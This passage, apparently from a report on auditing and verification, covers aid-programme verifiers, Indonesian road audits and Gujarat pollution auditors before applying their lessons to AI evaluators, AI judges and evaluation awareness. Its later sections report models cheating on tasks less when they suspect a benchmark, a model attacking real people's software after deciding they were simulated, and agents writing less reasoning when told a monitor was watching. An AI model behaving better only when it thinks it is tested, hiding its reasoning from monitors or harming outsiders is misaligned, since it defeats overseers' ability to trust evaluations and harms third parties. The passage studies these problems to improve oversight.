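
Verifiers have incentives of their own. In another part of Burkina Faso's programme, according to Gorman and colleagues, verifiers earned money for a patient only if the patient's answers matched the clinic's data, so they earned nothing if the patient was just out. The verifiers falsified data in most cases, deliberately and in an organised way. The Zimbabwean programme paid its verifiers by the day, which removed that reason to cheat but gave them less reason to search hard for patients.

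Some programmes also check the verifiers. In Côte d'Ivoire, a consulting firm, Ginger International, has done this since 2020. *Counter-verification in performance-based financing* (Kiendrébéogo, Bediakon and colleagues, 2025) reviews its first 14 rounds. The rules allow a difference of up to 10% between the first check and the second. For the quantity of services at referral hospitals, the average difference was 22.5%. For primary clinics, it stayed within the limit in only four rounds and showed no clear improvement.

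Much of this was due to poor filing. Inspectors found papers on floors and in corridors, and a document that disappears before the second visit counts against the first verifier even if it was there on the first. But the inspectors also found invoices written in several inks, which suggests forgery, and they couldn't recheck some patient interviews because nobody had done them. Several of the study's authors had carried out, commissioned or funded the rechecks, so two researchers from outside the programme did the analysis.

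Verification can also damage the work it is meant to protect. *Is Performance-Based Financing A Pathway to Strategic Purchasing in Sub-Saharan Africa?*, an evidence review, reports that supportive visits with useful feedback motivated health workers in Nigeria, Cameroon and Mozambique, while visits that only looked for faults discouraged those in Zimbabwe, Zambia, Burundi and Burkina Faso.

The cost of verifying reports varies widely. Grover and colleagues put it at about 1% of programme spending in Burundi in 2011, not counting staff time, but about 30 cents for every dollar of bonuses in Benin in 2013–14. At Benin's prices, a funder can't afford to check everything, so it has to decide how much to check and where.

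### The arithmetic of checking

Suppose a chatbot does something harmful in one conversation out of every 1,000, and a reviewer reads conversations drawn at random. Each has a 0.999 chance of being harmless, so the chance that *n* of them are all harmless is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful conversation, the reviewer needs this to fall to 5%:

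0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000.

The number of conversations a reviewer must read to find a rare behaviour is roughly three divided by the behaviour's rate. Finding behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 conversations therefore takes about 300,000 conversations, or 30,000 hours of reading at six minutes each. If the reviewer recognises only half of the harmful conversations, the conversations and hours needed both double.

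One case is also weak evidence of how common the behaviour is. If the rate is one in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 conversations would contain three cases on average, but it could easily contain one or six. Finding no cases in a sample that size makes a rate above one in 1,000 unlikely, but a service with ten million conversations a day could still have thousands of harmful ones.

Checks can also deter people from cheating in the first place, and here the penalty matters as much as the sample. In the effort model from the last section, a unit of real work earned 1 and a unit of gaming earned 2. If the payer detects a gamed unit with probability *p* and imposes a penalty *F*, gaming earns 2 − *pF* on average. It stops paying when this is less than 1, which means:

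*p* × *F* > 1.

If there is a 20% chance of a check, and checks always recognise gaming, the penalty has to exceed 5 per gamed unit. Taking back just the 2 that the agent earned is far too little, because gaming still earns 1.6 on average. A payer who only takes back false payments needs to catch more than half of them.

Burundi's rules, as Grover and colleagues describe them, show how easily an audit scheme can fail to deter misreporting. Each quarter, independent auditors visited a random quarter of the health centres in a few selected districts. A centre that had misreported by 10–20% was supposed to lose 10% of its bonus. Suppose a centre deserves a $100 bonus and claims $115. If it is caught, it might have to repay the $15 and lose another $11.50. Even in a selected district, the chance of a visit is 25%, so the expected cost is less than $7, while the gain is $15. Supervisors' monthly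 visits may stop such a claim, but the independent audit alone wouldn't deter it.

The same calculation applies to AI companies. If a large developer thinks it has a 20% chance of being caught, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover deters only concealment worth less than 0.6% of turnover. Lost customers and lawsuits add to the deterrent. The calculation doesn't apply to the model itself, which has no money to lose.

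### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

The formula predicts that even a certain audit will achieve little if the auditor can't prove wrongdoing or nobody punishes it. Olken tested the effect of a near-certain audit in *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), a study of 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with a government grant, typically about $8,800. The national audit agency would normally have audited about 4% of them. In 283 randomly chosen villages, officials learned before construction began that an audit was certain and that the auditors would present their findings at a public meeting.

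To measure theft, Olken needed to know what each road had really cost. Engineers dug ten holes in each road to measure the sand, rock and gravel. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Some sand always blows away or sinks, so the team also built four short test roads, where it knew nobody had stolen anything, and measured how much material was lost. Olken counted the difference between the village's accounts and the engineers' estimate as missing spending.

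In villages without the promise of an audit, 27.7% of spending on the road was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages with it. Olken puts the effect at about eight percentage points, or roughly $700 on a typical project, though the estimates range from about five to nine points depending on the statistical method. The threat of an audit seems to have caused the reduction, because villages that had an audit during construction did no better than those still waiting for one.

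Nearly a fifth of the money still disappeared because the audits proved little and village officials were rarely prosecuted. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of villages, but mostly suspicious faults of procedure, such as an incomplete ledger or a purchase without written bids. Olken estimates that missing spending fell to about 6% where the village head faced an election within two years and so had more to lose from a public reading.

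The audits also seem to have shifted some corruption into hiring. The auditors checked accounts and inspected the road, but didn't ask who got the jobs. In audited villages, relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road (the average for all households was 30%). They were also more likely to be in better-paid jobs, so favouritism is a likelier explanation than relatives being more reliable workers. An AI company that expects an audit of its chatbot's answers may similarly take less care over matters the audit doesn't cover, such as how the product stores personal data.

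Olken also tried having villagers do the monitoring. He sent out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40%, but overall missing spending barely changed. Missing wages fell sharply, but missing materials didn't. Workers had their own pay to defend, whereas a thinner layer of rock affected everyone, so no one in particular had reason to take it up.

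### Random or targeted visits

A funder with a limited budget wants to visit the clinics that over-report. Grover and colleagues compared ways of choosing them, using 2013 data from 140 Zambian clinics. In any quarter, 15% to 23% of clinics over-reported services by enough to raise their bonus by at least 10%, and random selection found offenders at the same rates. Returning to clinics that had over-reported in the previous quarter uncovered another false report in 39% to 45% of visits. Choosing clinics this way requires only a list of the previous quarter's results.

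The study's main claim is that a machine-learning method called a random forest does better still, with an accuracy of 77% to 89%. This is much less impressive than it looks, because accuracy also counts honest clinics that the model correctly calls honest. Most clinics are honest, so a rule that called all of them honest would have been right 77% to 85% of the time. In the last quarter, that rule would have beaten the model by 80% to 77%. The model's inputs also included the verified figures, which a programme learns only after it has sent the auditors.

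Knowing who earns what can also help verifiers decide where to look for over-reporting. The Zimbabwean programme paid more for patients aged 15 to 29, the group it most wanted to reach. *Factors associated with overreporting based on community verification results* (Gorman, Arce and colleagues, 2025) found that verifiers had more trouble locating these patients, and that those they did find were more than twice as likely to fail to confirm the record. These findings suggest where to look but don't prove fraud, since young men may also move more often. *Increasing the Use of Verification Results within Performance-Based Financing Programs* (Gorman, 2024) found that over-reporting in the register checks was more likely at locations with more staff.

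The case against purely random visits comes from environmental inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to double the rate of inspection at some factories, assigning the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. When inspectors chose for themselves, half the factories received less than one visit a year, while those they expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. Using a simulation, Duflo and colleagues estimate that visits chosen by inspectors reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits, which fits the result of the experiment. They also found that the regulator knew little about which factories polluted, so better information would have improved its choices.

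Random checks are still useful. Targeted visits find more offenders, but they can't show how common offending is, because inspectors choose clinics where they expect to find it. They also leave everyone outside the target group feeling safe. If clinics learn which signs attract an audit, they can avoid those signs, and a model trained on past audits will then be out of date. Grover and colleagues suggest retraining the model from time to time on a fresh random sample. An AI company can similarly have reviewers read conversations flagged by a filter to find harm, and a separate random sample to learn how much the filter misses.

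### When the polluter hires the auditor

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor also comes from Gujarat, though it concerns pollution rules rather than aid. Since 1996 the state has required certain polluting factories to submit a yearly report from a private audit firm. The factory chose and paid the firm, which is a familiar arrangement.

The formal safeguards were strong. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a certificate that they had to renew every two years. No firm could audit a factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of any auditor who filed a false report. Yet the average factory paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when the work would have cost most of them about 40,000. Evidently, many auditors were skipping some measurements.

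Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement for two years. The sample was 473 factories, and about half of them, chosen at random, came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
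- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. These repeat visits are called backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Backchecks at factories under the old rules found that, for 29% of readings, auditors had recorded a figure within the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For dust from chimneys, auditors put 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of the limit. The backchecks found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

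The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Some firms audited factories under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come simply from better auditors choosing the better-paid work. Some false reporting remained, since auditors still placed 39% of factories just inside the limit for dust, against 14% in the backchecks.

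The factories also became cleaner. A separate survey about six months after the last audit found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest factories. Those factories had good reason to worry about honest reports, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme polluters and had cut off water or electricity to about one factory in ten in the year before the study.

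The experiment can't show which part of the package mattered most, because every factory in the treatment group received all of it. Accuracy pay probably helped on its own, since reported pollution in that group jumped when that pay began, although the timing wasn't random. Higher fees alone probably wouldn't have worked, because an auditor could have kept the money and still invented the readings. An honest audit cost about 26,000 rupees more to carry out than an invented one, while the fee was only 21,000 rupees higher.

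The parts also depend on one another. If factories can still choose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency will keep getting work, whatever the fee. If the fee is too low, even an independent auditor can't afford to measure anything. Without backchecks, a factory can bribe its assigned auditor. If each reading has a 20% chance of a backcheck, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has an 89% chance that at least one of them will be checked (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

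### Outside evaluators of AI in 2026

AI companies mostly decide which outsiders can examine a model before its release or see logs and internal records. The European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, but Britain's AI Security Institute still depends on companies' cooperation.

Access to models can influence an evaluator in the same way that the fee influenced auditors in Gujarat. A government institute doesn't need the company's money, but it does need access to the company's next model. It may fear that the company will give that access to another evaluator if it publishes an unwelcome report, and may soften its wording even if the company never makes a threat.

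One remedy would be to place evaluators inside the companies. They would see far more than outsiders do, including systems that only employees use, but they would also spend their days with the people they are judging. In their Gujarat audit study, Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests. But in the study itself, the same audit firms became more honest when the incentives changed. So it matters most who appoints the evaluators, who can remove them and who repeats their work.

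A law could also require evaluators to hold a licence, but the evidence from Gujarat suggests that this isn't enough. All the auditors there had certificates, yet under the old rules 29% of their readings falsely showed compliance. A licence that a regulator can withdraw does give an evaluator something to lose, which may have made the backchecks a stronger deterrent. If no licence is required, a company unhappy with its evaluator can look for a more lenient newcomer, though assigning evaluators at random would prevent this more directly.

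Whether anyone acts on the findings matters even more. Honest audits reduced pollution because factories expected the regulator to act on them. If a government can act only against an imminent catastrophe, an evaluator who finds a serious but smaller danger may have no effect except through publicity. Indonesia's auditors had a similar problem, because nobody was prosecuted when they found that receipts were missing.

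A version of the Gujarat rules for AI would charge developers a levy, pay evaluators from it at a fixed rate, assign them at random and have a second evaluator repeat a fifth of the tests. Repeating a test is easier with an AI model than in a factory, because the model can be kept unchanged. However, the Gujarat experiment had between 34 and 42 audit firms, and far fewer evaluators can probably examine the most advanced models. Random assignment would offer little protection if there were only three organisations to choose from and all of them knew the company well.

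Backchecks are better suited to narrow claims, such as a test score or the share of conversations that contain a certain fault, than to matters of judgement. In Gujarat both auditors measured the same pollutants with the same methods, but two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model could help somebody build a weapon. Paying evaluators to agree on such questions would discourage the one who notices something new.

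To check claims about everyday use, the evaluator also needs a fair sample of logs. A company could hand over a sealed, numbered list of all its conversations, without their contents. The regulator would then draw numbers at random, and the company would have to produce those conversations with personal details removed. To check that the list is complete, the regulator could hold some conversations of its own through ordinary accounts and look for them. If the company had left out a random 5% of its traffic, a regulator that had held 60 conversations would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. This works only if the company can't tell which accounts belong to the regulator.

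### AI models as judges

No team of people can read millions of conversations, so companies increasingly need AI models to grade the output of other models. The grading models don't depend on clients for fees, but they can be biased in other ways.

AI judges tend to favour their own output, so a developer that lets a model grade itself may overrate it. Using a judge from another developer is a sensible precaution, but it helps less the more that judge shares the mistakes of the model it is judging. Two judges that each miss 10% of faults will together miss only 1% if their mistakes are unrelated. If they make the same mistakes, they will still miss 10%, and their agreement will make the result look more certain than it is. Even models from different developers may share mistakes if they were trained on similar text or on one another's answers.

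People can backcheck an AI judge in much the same way as the engineering colleges checked the auditors. Suppose the city uses one to grade all 20,000 of its chatbot's answers in a year, and the judge passes 19,000 and fails 1,000. This gives an accuracy of 95%, exactly on target. Caseworkers then regrade a random 500 of the passed answers and find that 15 are wrong, or 3%. They also regrade a random 200 of the failed answers and find that 150 really are wrong, or 75%. The estimated total is:

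19,000 × 3% + 1,000 × 75% = 570 + 750 = 1,320 wrong answers.

The chatbot's accuracy is then about 93.4%, which misses the target. The caseworkers have read 700 answers instead of 20,000. They shouldn't see the judge's verdict before giving their own, and they should know the benefit rules well enough to disagree with a confident explanation.

The caseworkers aren't fully independent either, because the city employs them and would like to report success. The city could ask a neighbouring city's benefits office to choose a sample of the same answers and regrade them.

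## Behaviour that changes under observation

An honest auditor who measures everything correctly may still get a poor picture of ordinary days, because people often work differently when someone is watching. Researchers call this the observation effect, or the Hawthorne effect. AI models can also respond to signs of testing, which makes their behaviour in use harder to predict from tests.

### The official visit

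Robert Chambers, a British researcher on rural poverty, described short official visits to villages in *Rural Development: Putting the Last First* (1983). Officials from the city drive out in the dry season, when the roads are passable and fewer people are hungry or ill. They stop at places near a tarred road, often ones with a project to show, and talk mainly to men and local leaders. They rarely meet people who are sick or away working, and politeness discourages them from asking awkward questions.

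Most of these biases affect who and what the visitor sees, and staying longer and taking a different route would correct many of them. But Chambers also described showpiece projects whose members knew what to tell visitors, so the visit itself changed what the visitors found.

This differs from false reporting, such as a nurse recording a patient who doesn't exist. If a nurse washes her hands only because an inspector is in the room, the inspector's note that she washed them is true, and an audit of the notes would find nothing wrong. The mistake comes later, when somebody treats the note as evidence of what she does on other days.

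The name "Hawthorne effect" comes from a factory near Chicago where, in the 1920s, output supposedly rose whenever researchers changed the lighting, even when they made it dim again. David Evans, an economist at the World Bank, explains in a blog post that the researchers always changed the lights on a Sunday, and workers produced more on Mondays anyway. The data still show some signs of an observation effect, but later studies provide much better evidence of one.

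### Doctors in Tanzania and health workers in Kenya

To measure an observation effect, researchers need to know what people do when no observer is present. *Outpatient process quality evaluation and the Hawthorne Effect* (Leonard and Masatu, 2006) used interviews with patients in the Arusha region of Tanzania, some of whom had seen a doctor before the observer arrived and some after. The questions matched items on the observer's checklist, such as whether the doctor had asked how long the illness had lasted or had taken the patient's temperature.

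According to the patients, quality was steady before the observer arrived, rose by 13 percentage points when the observer came in, and then fell steadily, returning to about its earlier level between the 10th and 15th consultations. An observer alone would have seen only good care getting worse, and might have blamed tiredness. Answers from patients seen before the observer arrived showed that the good care at the start of the observation was unusual.

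Patients don't remember everything. Brinda Gokul and a colleague, who reviewed research on the observation effect for a World Bank blog, report that patients and observers agreed on about 70% of the items. Random memory lapses would blur the results but wouldn't produce a jump just as the observer walked in. If the observer's presence had impressed patients and made their answers more generous, the answers should have stayed generous while the observer remained.

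*Using the Hawthorne effect to examine the gap* (Leonard and Masatu, 2008) suggests why the improvement faded. The observer was also a doctor, whose arrival reminded the doctor being watched of professional standards. But the observer gave no feedback, and the doctor being watched gained nothing by impressing a researcher. It is uncertain exactly when care returned to normal, because the team had reports from only about 11 patients per doctor after the observer arrived.

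The 2008 paper also uses the effect to find out how much better doctors could do. A doctor who improves when observed, with the same kind of patients on the same morning, doesn't lack training or equipment. The average doctor did about half of what the medical protocol recommended, and 10 percentage points more when the team first arrived. In some organisations doctors barely changed, apparently because they already worked close to their best. By contrast, one doctor described a supervisor who stayed in an air-conditioned car with the engine running and asked staff to bring out the logbooks for signature.

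In Kenya, the charity CARE trained volunteers to treat sick children in their villages, and evaluated them for a day at the district hospital. Rowe, Olewe and colleagues (2006), in *The influence of observation and setting on community health workers’ practices*, compared 103 volunteers' hospital consultations with their village registers from the previous 90 days. They counted a treatment error whenever a volunteer failed to prescribe something that their own findings called for. Volunteers made such errors with 51% of the children who needed treatment in the villages. The rate at the hospital was about 35%, which was 16.4 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 7.1 to 25.6).

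Some of this gap may be due to the hospital rather than the observers. The light may have been better, for example, or the volunteers may have had more faith in the drug supply. Rowe and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations, because all the observation took place in the hospital. Volunteers also made fewer errors on the in-patient ward, where staff supervised the exercise but didn't watch each consultation. So knowing about a study may be enough to change how people work. In another example, from Gokul, paramedics filed 20% fewer incomplete reports after a written notice of a coming audit.

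### How to measure an ordinary day

Unannounced visits stop staff from preparing, for example by tidying the storeroom or calling in an absent colleague. The engineers who repeated auditors' readings in Gujarat came without warning for this reason. But the Tanzanian doctors improved as soon as the observer arrived, without any preparation, so surprise alone wouldn't have shown how they normally worked.

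An actor who poses as a patient avoids this problem if the doctor never finds out which patient was acting. Every doctor can also be given the same case, which makes comparisons fairer. But an actor can't fake a broken leg or a baby's pneumonia, and the visit takes time from real patients. Researchers can ask doctors to consent in advance to an unannounced visit, which reduces the deception but may make doctors suspicious of ordinary patients. Leonard and Masatu also used actors but told the doctors they were acting, so those sessions tested what the doctors knew rather than what they usually did.

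Observers can also stay until people get used to them. Evans recommends trusting the last observations more than the first. If Leonard and Masatu are right about why the effect faded, this works best for researchers who can't reward or punish anyone, because a doctor may never relax in front of an inspector who can close the clinic.

Finally, an evaluator can use data that somebody collects anyway, such as the Kenyan registers, or measure without being noticed. Gokul reports several comparisons of this kind:

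| Behaviour | Without a known observer | With a known observer |
|---|---|---|
| Morning latrine visits per household in Orissa, India (hidden sensor on the door) | 2.11 | 2.71 |
| Use of hand rub by intensive-care staff (covert observer) | 29% | 45% |
| Antibiotics prescribed for viral infections, where they don't help (medical records) | 46% | 17% |

Many of these studies were small and short. Hidden measurement also raises questions of consent, especially in latrines. Ordinary records avoid some of these questions but may be incomplete or false, so evaluators still have to verify them.

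An Indian experiment described by Evans suggests another approach: measuring something that people can't improve for a single visit. Some schools paid teachers bonuses linked to pupils' test scores, and observers visited these schools and a comparison group without bonuses. Teachers in both groups behaved the same when observed, but pupils in the bonus schools got higher scores. Pupils in the comparison group did no better than those in schools that the researchers had mostly left alone. Anyone judging the bonuses by watching lessons would have concluded that they had no effect.

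### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's belief, right or wrong, that somebody is testing it. This belief may show in the model's answer or in the reasoning it writes beforehand. Researchers can also look in the model's internal activity for signs of the belief when the model hasn't written it down.

Suspicion distorts a test result only if two conditions hold. The model must suspect tests more often than it suspects real use, and it must behave differently when it suspects. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1% of cases where it suspects a test and in 10% of cases where it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90% of tests but only 5% of real uses, the rates of harm are:

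Tests: 0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 10% = 1.9%

Real use: 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.55%

The tests understate the harm by a factor of five. But if the model did harm in 4% of cases whether or not it suspected it was being tested, the rate in tests would match the rate in real use.

There is good evidence that models often suspect they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 96% of cases. The model didn't necessarily believe this, but at that rate only 40 in 1,000 such tests would show what it does when the thought doesn't come up, which leaves few cases for comparison. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese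 models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being tested.

Anthropic's own investigations similarly found Mythos 5.2 more aware of its situation than its recent predecessors, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the online forum LessWrong (cheema, 2026). The post adds that Anthropic acknowledges evaluation awareness affects the company's confidence in the model's safety.

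Models seem to suspect they are being tested far more often during tests than during real use. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking*, a newsletter article, reports that earlier Claude models showed signs of unvoiced suspicion in 16% of safety tests and 26% of coding benchmarks, but in less than 1% of normal use. These figures come from a method that translates a model's internal activity into words. A commenter on *Predicting LLM safety before release*, a post about OpenAI's research, noted that models also voice suspicion in real use when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly.

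### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2, which cheema quotes, describes automated tests in which investigators examined the model's internal activity. An AI judge scored whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that influence a substantive choice. The judge found this in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But as cheema objects, the figure doesn't show whether the influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

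Experiments that change what a model believes, or what somebody tells it, are more informative. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes one that Anthropic ran on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, and the model then voiced less suspicion and misbehaved more. This suggests that suspicion had been improving its test results. The intervention may have had other effects, since a feature for suspicious content probably does more than detect tests.

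*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post by peralice (2026), describes a simpler experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards. The task tempted the model to cheat, and it did so in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, it cheated in only 7%. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

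Researchers at OpenAI found that a model's behaviour depends more on what it thinks a test is for than on whether it knows it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examines how six models respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. Telling the models that they were being evaluated produced no significant change, but telling them the purpose of the test changed the results substantially. Correct and incorrect purposes had opposite effects. This is compatible with peralice's result, because the added line mentioned behaviour and so hinted at the purpose.

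All six models did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the purpose of the test. A model might mistake a test of caution for a test of persistence and continue despite a warning. The Tanzanian doctors knew what another doctor would consider good care, so their work improved when they were observed. A model has to infer what its testers want, and a safe model that infers wrongly can look dangerous.

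A model that wrongly guesses its situation is simulated can also do real harm. In July 2026, during one of the AI Security Institute's security tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model's reasoning includes a belief that nothing is real.

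So a model that suspects it is being tested can behave better or worse, and nobody can correct a test score by assuming that real behaviour is worse. This also makes progress hard to judge. The AI Security Institute and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Either better training or greater awareness of the test could explain a falling rate of bad behaviour.

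### The remedies applied to AI

Unannounced tests help stop a company from preparing its product for the inspector, as Volkswagen did with its cars. A regulator can run them through ordinary accounts at times it doesn't disclose. Keeping the date secret makes no difference to the model itself, because a model doesn't prepare in advance, but its behaviour can change if the material it is given looks like a test.

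Observing a model for longer probably won't help much either. The doctors got used to the observer because they remembered the previous ten patients. A model normally starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so the 500th test is as new to it as the first. A product that keeps a memory between conversations could differ, and a model's suspicion might weaken during one very long task, but the Tanzanian result gives no reason to expect either. Suspicion also increased from one Claude model to the next, which suggests that later training can make a model more suspicious.

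A long stay can still help an evaluator observe the company. Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives evaluation awareness as one reason this isn't enough, and argues for evaluators with the same access as employees. These evaluators could follow a model through development and see how staff respond to warning signs. Apollo has been taking steps to become such an evaluator, so it has a stake in the argument.

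The closest equivalent to an actor posing as a patient is a test that looks like ordinary use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes OpenAI's method, which starts from real conversations with identifying details removed. Researchers keep the beginning of each conversation and have the new model continue it. Because real users wrote the opening, it contains fewer of the oddities that show a scenario is invented.

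These replays cover only situations that have already come up, and people may use a new model in new ways. They work less well for long tasks with tools, because the researchers have to imitate the files, websites and colleagues that the model would deal with. The most dangerous situations are rare in real logs, so testers still have to invent them, and invented situations are more likely to look staged.

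It is also hard to know whether a test is realistic enough. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that any measure of realism needs checking against data from real use. A model's failure to mention being tested proves little unless researchers know how often it suspects a test without saying so. If very lifelike tests teach a model that convincing situations are often tests, it may also mistake a real situation for a test, as Mythos 5 did.

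### Watching real use, and what it costs in privacy

Logs of real use are the AI equivalent of the Kenyan registers. They show how the model behaves with people who have real problems, in proportions no tester could guess. OpenAI says this evidence is less likely to be distorted by models behaving differently when tested.

Permanent monitoring also has an advantage over occasional visits. A doctor behaves differently when a visitor is present, but if somebody watches every day, the observed behaviour is the ordinary behaviour. Similarly, a model that is always monitored may still react to the monitor, but evaluators no longer have to work out how it behaves without one. However, the reaction can reduce the information available to the monitor. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor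 was watching. A developer should therefore record what the agent did as well as its written reasoning.

Monitoring real use can't replace tests, because it finds harm only after somebody has suffered it. Whether a model will help to build a weapon, for example, needs to be tested before people use it. For common, less serious faults, such as flattery or wrong advice about benefits, monitoring is a better guide than tests.

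Reading users' conversations intrudes on their privacy. Reviewers may have to read thousands of conversations to find a rare fault, and some will be about illness, debt or a failing marriage. Removing names doesn't always help, since a detailed story can identify somebody. Users may also change their own behaviour if they know that strangers might read what they write. A person who is afraid to ask about an addiction benefits less from the service, and the logs are then a poor record of what people need.

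OpenAI says developers usually can't share conversations with outside researchers because the conversations are private. This leaves outsiders with artificial tests, which models are most likely to recognise. As models get better at recognising tests, the developer's advantage over its overseers grows. As a compromise, an outside evaluator could write the questions, such as how often the model discouraged a valid claim, and the company could run them on its logs and release only the counts. The evaluator would still need a small sample of conversations, with the users' consent, to check the counts.

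### Testing the product that people use

A test can also mislead when the model does not detect that it is being tested, if the testers use a different version of the product from the public. This resembles the hospital and village problem in Kenya. The same problem came up before the US elections of November 2026, when researchers put real voters' questions to seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. McQue (2026) reported the results for NPR, the American public radio network, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

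In October, 13.9% of AI chatbots' answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline, according to a summary of NPR's report in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). Claude did worst, with errors in one in three answers, compared with one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

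Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, because part of the test used its interface for software developers instead of the website that voters use. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website. If so, the missing safeguards explain little of Claude's error rate. The strength of this evidence depends on how many questions the researchers repeated. With 100 separate questions on each version and error rates near 30%, chance could produce a difference of up to about 13 percentage points. Asking both versions the same questions on the same day would give a clearer answer.

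The right version to test depends on whose experience the test is meant to describe. If it is that of voters who visit Claude's website, testers should use the website. The city with the benefits chatbot buys its model through a developer interface and adds its own instructions and benefit rules, so it would learn little from a score measured on any company's public website. Its testers should ask their questions on the city's page, through the same kind of account that residents use.

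## Measuring what a deployed system changed

Suppose the share of entitled households that receive housing benefit reaches 66% in December 2028, as the city planned. The chatbot may have caused the rise. But higher rents may also have made claiming worthwhile for more households, or a local charity may have started helping people with the forms. The city's records could look the same in each case, because monitoring shows that an indicator moved but not why.

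To find the chatbot's effect, the city needs the counterfactual, the share that would have received the benefit without the chatbot. If that is 64%, the chatbot added 2 of the 6 points. If it is 68%, the chatbot lowered the share by 2 points, even though the city met its target. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so evaluators estimate it, usually from similar people or places that the programme didn't reach.

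Evaluators distinguish attribution from contribution. Attribution means working out how much of a change the programme caused, such as 2 points of a 6-point change. Contribution is the weaker claim that the programme was one of the causes.

### The Millennium Villages

The Millennium Villages Project set out to show that poor African villages could escape extreme poverty in five years if they received enough help at once. From 2004 it provided 14 groups of villages with fertiliser, bednets, clinics, schools and roads. It cost about $150 per villager per year, roughly as much as each villager's annual income.

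In June 2010 the project published results for five sites, comparing each with itself three years earlier. Clemens and Demombynes (2010), in *When Does Rigorous Impact Evaluation Make a Difference?*, checked three of the sites against household surveys of the surrounding regions. These are some of their figures for Sauri, in Kenya:

| Indicator | 2005 | 2008 | Change (points) | Change beyond the regional trend (points) |
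|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children vaccinated against measles | 67% | 98% | +31 | +12 |
| Children under five sleeping under a treated bednet | 10% | 62% | +52 | +21 |
| People aged 15–49 tested for HIV in the past year | 14% | 58% | +44 | +28 |
| Households with a mobile phone | 10% | 40% | +30 | 0 |
| Births with a skilled attendant | 51% | 46% | −5 | −12 |
| Children under two with stunted growth | 62% | 38% | −24 | −22 |

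The last column is a difference-in-differences estimate, which subtracts the change in the comparison area from the change at the site. In the countryside around Sauri, measles vaccination rose from 44% in 2003 to 75% in 2008, equivalent to about 19 points over three years. Subtracting that from Sauri's 31-point increase leaves 12 points.

The project had listed the fourfold rise in mobile phones among its "biggest impacts" in Sauri, but phones spread just as fast in the rest of the region. Comparison with the region hardly reduced the apparent fall in stunting, however. Across the three countries, such comparisons substantially reduced the apparent improvement in 18 of 25 cases. They reduced the gains least in Nigeria, where bednet use rose by 36 percentage points at the site and barely changed around it.

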